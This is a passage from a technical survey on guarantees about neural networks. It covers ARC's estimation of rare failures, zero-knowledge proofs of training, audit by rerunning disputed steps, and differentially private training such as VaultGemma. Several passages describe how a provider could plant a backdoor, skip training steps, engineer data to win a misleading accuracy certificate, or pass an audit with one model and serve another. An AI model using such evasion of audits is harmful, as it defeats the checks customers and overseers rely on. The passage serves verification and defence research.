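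Assuming that errors have random, independent signs makes a big difference when the errors add up. If a calculation contains 100 errors, each either −1 or 1, a proof without this assumption must allow for a total of 100. Under the assumption, the total rarely exceeds 20.

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) applied the idea to a transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers, similar to those of Gross and colleagues. The program follows the distribution of each quantity through the network, storing ten averages for each distribution and treating most quantities as independent. In about three seconds, it estimated that the network gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.99992, while the true average was 0.99990. For ten numbers, Gross and colleagues' best short proof guaranteed 91.4%.

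The estimate is not a guarantee, and it can be too high, which is the dangerous kind of error. When Wu added random noise to the network's weights, the estimates exceeded the true values by about 2.5 percentage points on average.

ARC wants estimates that are at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling works well for measuring ordinary accuracy, but it can easily miss a catastrophic behaviour that occurs once in a billion inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that an estimator should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. ARC hopes to infer the probability of a rare failure from the model's weights, even if no test has produced that failure.

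ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that beat sampling for wide networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training can create the kind of dependence that the estimator assumes is absent. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes some progress on trained two-layer networks. An ARC researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using such learned structure to improve an estimate.

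This work is still at an early stage. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with only 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC fully explained the 10-parameter version, which reads two numbers, and calculated its error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights. ARC thinks it more or less understands a 32-parameter version.

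The next network ARC studied in depth has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, but could not turn this into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Running the network on 10,000 random lists would give the accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

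### Loose bounds or missing understanding

The experiments with four numbers show how much a guarantee can depend on the bounding method alone. One part of each network carries the last number straight to the output, and the researchers knew that its effect was small. Bounding that part's small irregularities with a standard method gave a guarantee of almost 0%, while a tighter method gave 63% for about the same number of operations. Wu's result also suggests that worst-case assumptions cause most of the loss in the longer proofs, since an estimate based on the same breakdown of the network was almost exact. For the 432-parameter network, ARC has not explained most of the neurons, so better bounds on the ones it has explained would not be enough.

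A direct test would be to replace the unexplained part of a network with random values of the same size. If accuracy stays the same, that part was not contributing to it, and the proof guarantees less accuracy than the network achieves only because it assumes the worst case for that part. If accuracy falls, the explanation is missing part of the mechanism. In a simple version of this test, deleting the effect of position on attention did not reduce accuracy.

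Hand-built networks would provide another test, because their designers know the whole mechanism. ARC has built one that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 99% accuracy, using 22 neurons. If a method gives tight bounds on this network but loose ones on a network trained for the same task, researchers probably don't understand the trained network well enough. If the bounds are loose on both, the method needs improvement.

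The two causes may be hard to separate if what researchers don't understand is why small errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for this that a person could understand. If so, a short proof would have to keep its worst-case assumptions, however well researchers understood the rest of the network.

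## Cryptographic and privacy guarantees about training

Proofs based on a network's mechanism work only if somebody understands that mechanism. Proof of training and differential privacy avoid this requirement because they concern the training process instead of the finished network. Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the model. Neither guarantee establishes how the model will respond to a particular input.

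### From a training step to a proof

Companies often pay a provider to train or fine-tune a model. The provider could skip steps, use less data than promised or plant a backdoor, and the customer would see only the finished weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that it followed the agreed procedure without revealing the weights or the data.

The provider first writes training as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts wx for an input x. If the correct answer is y and the loss is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η computes four values:

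- the prediction, p = wx
- the error, e = p − y
- the gradient, g = ex
- the new weight, w′ = w − ηg

With w = 2, x = 3, y = 5 and η = 0.1, these are 6, 1, 3 and 1.7. The provider must prove it knows numbers that satisfy all four equations. A training step for a large model has billions of such equations. The proof techniques need exact arithmetic, so the provider stores fractions as whole numbers (1.7 becomes 1,700 thousandths) and calculates modulo a large prime.

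*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main components of these proofs. The provider first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints of the weights, the data and the intermediate values. The fingerprints do not reveal these values, and the provider cannot change the values later without detection. Functions such as softmax are awkward to write as sums and products, so the provider proves that every input-output pair appears in a public table. It uses a method called sumcheck for matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a long sum.

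Suppose the provider commits to four values, f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 1, f(1,0) = 4 and f(1,1) = 2, and claims that they add up to 10. The formula f(a,b) = 3 + a − 2b gives all four, and it is also defined for other values of a and b.

1. The provider adds f(a,0) and f(a,1) and sends the result, 4 + 2a. The verifier checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 7. Since 4 + 2a is then 18, the provider must now show that f(7,0) and f(7,1) add up to 18.
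3. The provider sends f(7,b), which is 10 − 2b. Its values at b = 0 and b = 1 are 10 and 8, so the sum is right.
4. The verifier picks a random value for b, say 4, and uses the commitment to check that f(7,4) really is 2.

A provider who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random value of a almost always leaves the provider with another false claim to defend, and the last check exposes it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. For matrix products, the provider sends quadratic functions instead of lines, but the argument is the same.

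### From logistic regression to 13 billion parameters

Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression with about a thousand weights. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) extended such proofs to neural networks with millions of parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which can cover a whole training run with one short proof. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied proofs of training to language models.

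The table shows the resources needed to prove one training step. The figures for Kaizen and ZKAudit, another 2024 system, come from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Network | Parameters | Examples per step | Prover time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Eight layers | 10 million | 64 | under 1 second | – |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | – | 5.5 minutes | 9 kB |
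| Kaizen | Simplified VGG-11 | 10 million | 16 | 15 minutes | 1.6 MB |
| zkLoRA | OPT-13B | 13 billion | 1 | 4 minutes, plus 9 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments |

Kaizen does extra work at every step, because each new proof also attests that the previous proof was valid. The last proof therefore covers the whole run. It stays at about 1.6 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps came before. (An early version of the paper gave 22 minutes per step and 1.36 megabytes.)

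Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that the prover's work still grows with the length of the run in all protocols that prove the entire training process. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 3,125 steps of 16 images each, which Kaizen's prover would need about a month to prove.

The jump to 13 billion parameters is smaller than it looks because Liao and colleagues proved steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, LoRA might train 80,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The proof still has to cover the calculation forward and backward through the whole model, but only the correction changes.

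Each of these proofs covers one step on one example. If the provider had to redo all the commitments at every step, a thousand steps on OPT-13B would take about nine days on one GPU. Xia and colleagues list another system, VFT, that combines the proofs for individual steps into one certificate for a whole fine-tuning run. It takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but they found no reported model size. The largest model with a published proof of a training step therefore has 13 billion parameters, and it isn't clear how large a model anyone has covered for a whole run.

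Xia and colleagues report that proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. AI hardware is designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Proving one step on a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the work fits on one processor only because the program handles the layers one at a time.

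### A plan for frontier models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that proving a frontier training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. It also notes that existing proofs cover a fixed-point version of the calculation instead of the floating-point one that GPUs perform.

One proposal is to prove only a sample of the actual floating-point operations. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate values, and an auditor's devices would record the traffic between machines. The auditor would later pick training steps at random. The developer would rerun those steps and prove that a random selection of the operations in them matched both the hashes and the recorded traffic.

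Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, excluding the proofs. They think a deployable prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built the system yet, and the design doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters at a time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

### Rerunning disputed steps

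A customer can avoid most of the computation that a cryptographic proof requires by having somebody else repeat the training. If the two sets of weights differ, the parties need to find out who made the mistake without doing another whole run.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer and an auditor both store hashes of the weights at regular intervals. A binary search finds the first interval where their hashes disagree, which takes 20 comparisons for a million intervals. A judge then has to examine only that interval. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, so the judge needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. It guarantees the customer the right result if at least one of the hired providers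 is honest.

Both schemes require honest parties to get identical weights. Different types of GPU usually produce different weights because they add numbers in different orders and the rounding differences grow over thousands of steps. An older method, proof of learning, accepted weights that were close but not identical. Other researchers showed that a dishonest trainer could exploit this tolerance to forge a valid-looking record.

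Srivastava and colleagues calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's results to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between machines. Differences can remain when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on one machine becomes 2 and 2.5001 on another becomes 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies those choices.

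This gave identical weights on three types of GPU for ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and GPT-2 (117 million). The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the record for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step. On the network used to test Kaizen, training and auditing together took six seconds per step, compared with the 22 minutes Kaizen reported at the time.

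Arun and colleagues instead force every machine to add numbers in the same order. This made training about 60% slower for a Llama model with a billion parameters.

Another approach is to tolerate small differences up to a measured limit. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared honest runs on ten GPUs to set a limit on how far two calculations of the same gradient may differ. Random checks against this limit added 14.3% overhead to training. None of the attacks tested succeeded, including one designed to stay within the limit. However, the limit comes from measurements, so there is no proof that every harmful change would exceed it.

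Checking training steps at random saves computation but easily misses a single false step. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), by Xia, Xu and Wang, an auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of finding a single false step, and a 41% chance of finding at least one if ten are false. Raising the chance of finding a single false step to 90% requires 180 checks. Unusual changes in the loss or the weights can help the auditor choose which steps to check, but in tests on a seven-billion-parameter model they flagged 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate and only 1 of 15 skipped updates. *ReplayAudit* also reports reproducing 2,100 LoRA steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so rerunning steps already works at about the model size that zero-knowledge proofs have reached.

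The auditor in these schemes needs access to the weights and the training data. A company that wants to keep them secret has to find an auditor it trusts or pay to compute a zero-knowledge proof.

### Valid certificates that mislead

A valid cryptographic certificate can still mislead users about a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) examines schemes that certify properties such as accuracy or fairness without revealing the model. Most certify the model's behaviour only on a fixed audit dataset. A dishonest provider could engineer the training data to get a certificate of more than 99% accuracy for a model that was less than 30% accurate on new samples from the same distribution.

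The attack exploits the false assumption that a model will do as well on other data as it did on the audit data. The cryptography still holds, and the certificate is correct about the audit data. A proof of training would not necessarily help, because a provider can follow the stated procedure on training data chosen to mislead.

Luck and colleagues define what a certificate should guarantee about new data and give a general protocol that they prove meets the definition. One safeguard against tailoring a model to the audit is requiring the provider to commit to the weights before anyone chooses the audit data. A model that is right on 30% of new samples has about a one in 170,000 chance of getting ten random ones all right.

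Liang and colleagues use this order in zkLLMPoT, where the provider commits to a language model, the auditor chooses some text, and the provider proves how well the model predicts it. Although Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, it covers no training steps, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long training took. They estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They got these estimates by adding up timings for separate operations, and did not produce a complete proof for any of the models.

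Fresh audit data would still be unlikely to reveal a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers. The provider could also pass the audit with one model and then serve another. To rule this out, it would have to prove that each response came from the committed weights. Xia and colleagues survey several systems that produce such proofs. The fastest, from the company Attestable, handles 53 tokens per second on the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4.

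### What differential privacy limits

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, including personal information. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a general limit on how much a calculation's result can reveal about any one record.

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single unit, such as one image or one passage of text. Training involves random choices, so each dataset leads to a range of possible models with different probabilities. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

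Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε measures privacy loss, not the radius of a perturbation region. If ε and δ are both zero, the unit has no effect on the result. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an outcome with a 1% probability without the unit can have a probability of at most 7.4% plus δ with it. Ignoring δ, someone who thought there was an even chance that the unit was in the training data could become at most 88% sure after studying the model.

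Martín Abadi and colleagues showed in 2016 how to train neural networks under this definition. Their method, DP-SGD, changes the ordinary training step:

1. Choose a random batch of examples and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Shorten any gradient whose Euclidean length exceeds a limit C, so that its length is exactly C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
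4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights as usual.

With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). No example, however unusual, can move the total by more than 1, and the noise partly hides a change of that size. Each step leaks a little information, and a calculation called privacy accounting combines these leaks into an overall ε and δ.

### From MNIST to VaultGemma

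Abadi and colleagues began with MNIST, where the protected unit was a single image. A small network with one hidden layer reached about 95% accuracy at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, both with δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with about 98% without privacy.

Larger networks are harder to train this way because every parameter receives its own noise. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With a billion parameters and σ = 0.614, the noise vector's length is about 19,000 times C. A batch of 1,000 examples can produce a total gradient of at most 1,000 times C, so the noise would be at least 19 times as long as the gradient.

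Google addressed this problem by using very large batches. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained privately from the start, using this value of σ and batches averaging about 518,000 text sequences. Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such large batches practical, and trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of its own AI chips. At its release, VaultGemma was the largest openly available language model trained entirely with differential privacy.

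VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee protects individual 1,024-token sequences, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
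| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues liken VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the factual accuracy of generated text. On three sets of topics, VaultGemma scored 5 to 11 points below Gemma 3 1B on average and up to 16 points above GPT-2. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older data and design of Gemma 2.

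To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or close copies from VaultGemma, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested produced some. The result is stronger than what the proof guarantees, since ε = 2 still allows a single sequence to have a noticeable effect. But the test used only one way of extracting text, so a better attack might still recover information from the training data.

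### Why the proof ignores the learned function

The privacy accounting needs only the noise level, the number of steps and the chance that a given sequence enters a batch. It doesn't use the weights or even the number of layers. Clipping limits the influence of each sequence whatever its gradient is, and the noise is scaled to that limit. The same argument applies at every step, whatever the current weights are.

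Randomized smoothing, like differentially private training, gets its proof from added noise, whereas a verifier such as CROWN has to bound every layer. The privacy accounting for VaultGemma would be no harder if the model had a trillion parameters. Training would be harder, because the noise vector would be about 32 times as long, and without larger batches the model would get worse.

The guarantee also holds for anything later derived from the model without the original data. Text that VaultGemma generates, or a version fine-tuned on other data, reveals no more about a protected sequence than the weights do.

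This works because the property concerns the influence of the data, which the developer can limit directly at each step. Clipping can ensure that no sequence moves the total by more than C. No comparable limit on the gradients would ensure that a model never gives harmful advice, because that depends on what the finished model computes. A differentially private classifier can still be easy to fool with adversarial examples, and a private language model can still write false or dangerous text.

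### What privacy training leaves exposed

The unit a guarantee protects matters as much as ε. A document in VaultGemma's training data could appear up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy of a sequence as a separate unit. The general rule for groups multiplies ε by the number of copies, so seven copies raise it from 2 to 14. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, the guarantee then offers almost no protection. The same problem affects a long document split across several sequences, or a person whose address appears on many websites.

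Even δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is not negligible when the dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences. A procedure that published each sequence in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition and publish one or two sequences on average. DP-SGD does not do this, but the two published numbers alone don't rule it out.

The guarantee doesn't cover VaultGemma's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because Google built it without differential privacy. It also doesn't protect what users type into the model, or private data that a company later uses for ordinary fine-tuning.

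Outsiders also have to trust that the developer clipped the gradients and added the noise, because they cannot check this from the finished weights. A proof of training could establish it in principle. VeriDP, one of the systems in Xia and colleagues' survey, proves these operations for models of up to 11.2 million parameters, taking 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core. VaultGemma's training processed about 52 billion sequences, counting repeats. At 8.5 seconds each, the proofs would take some 14,000 years on one core, even for a model about a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.
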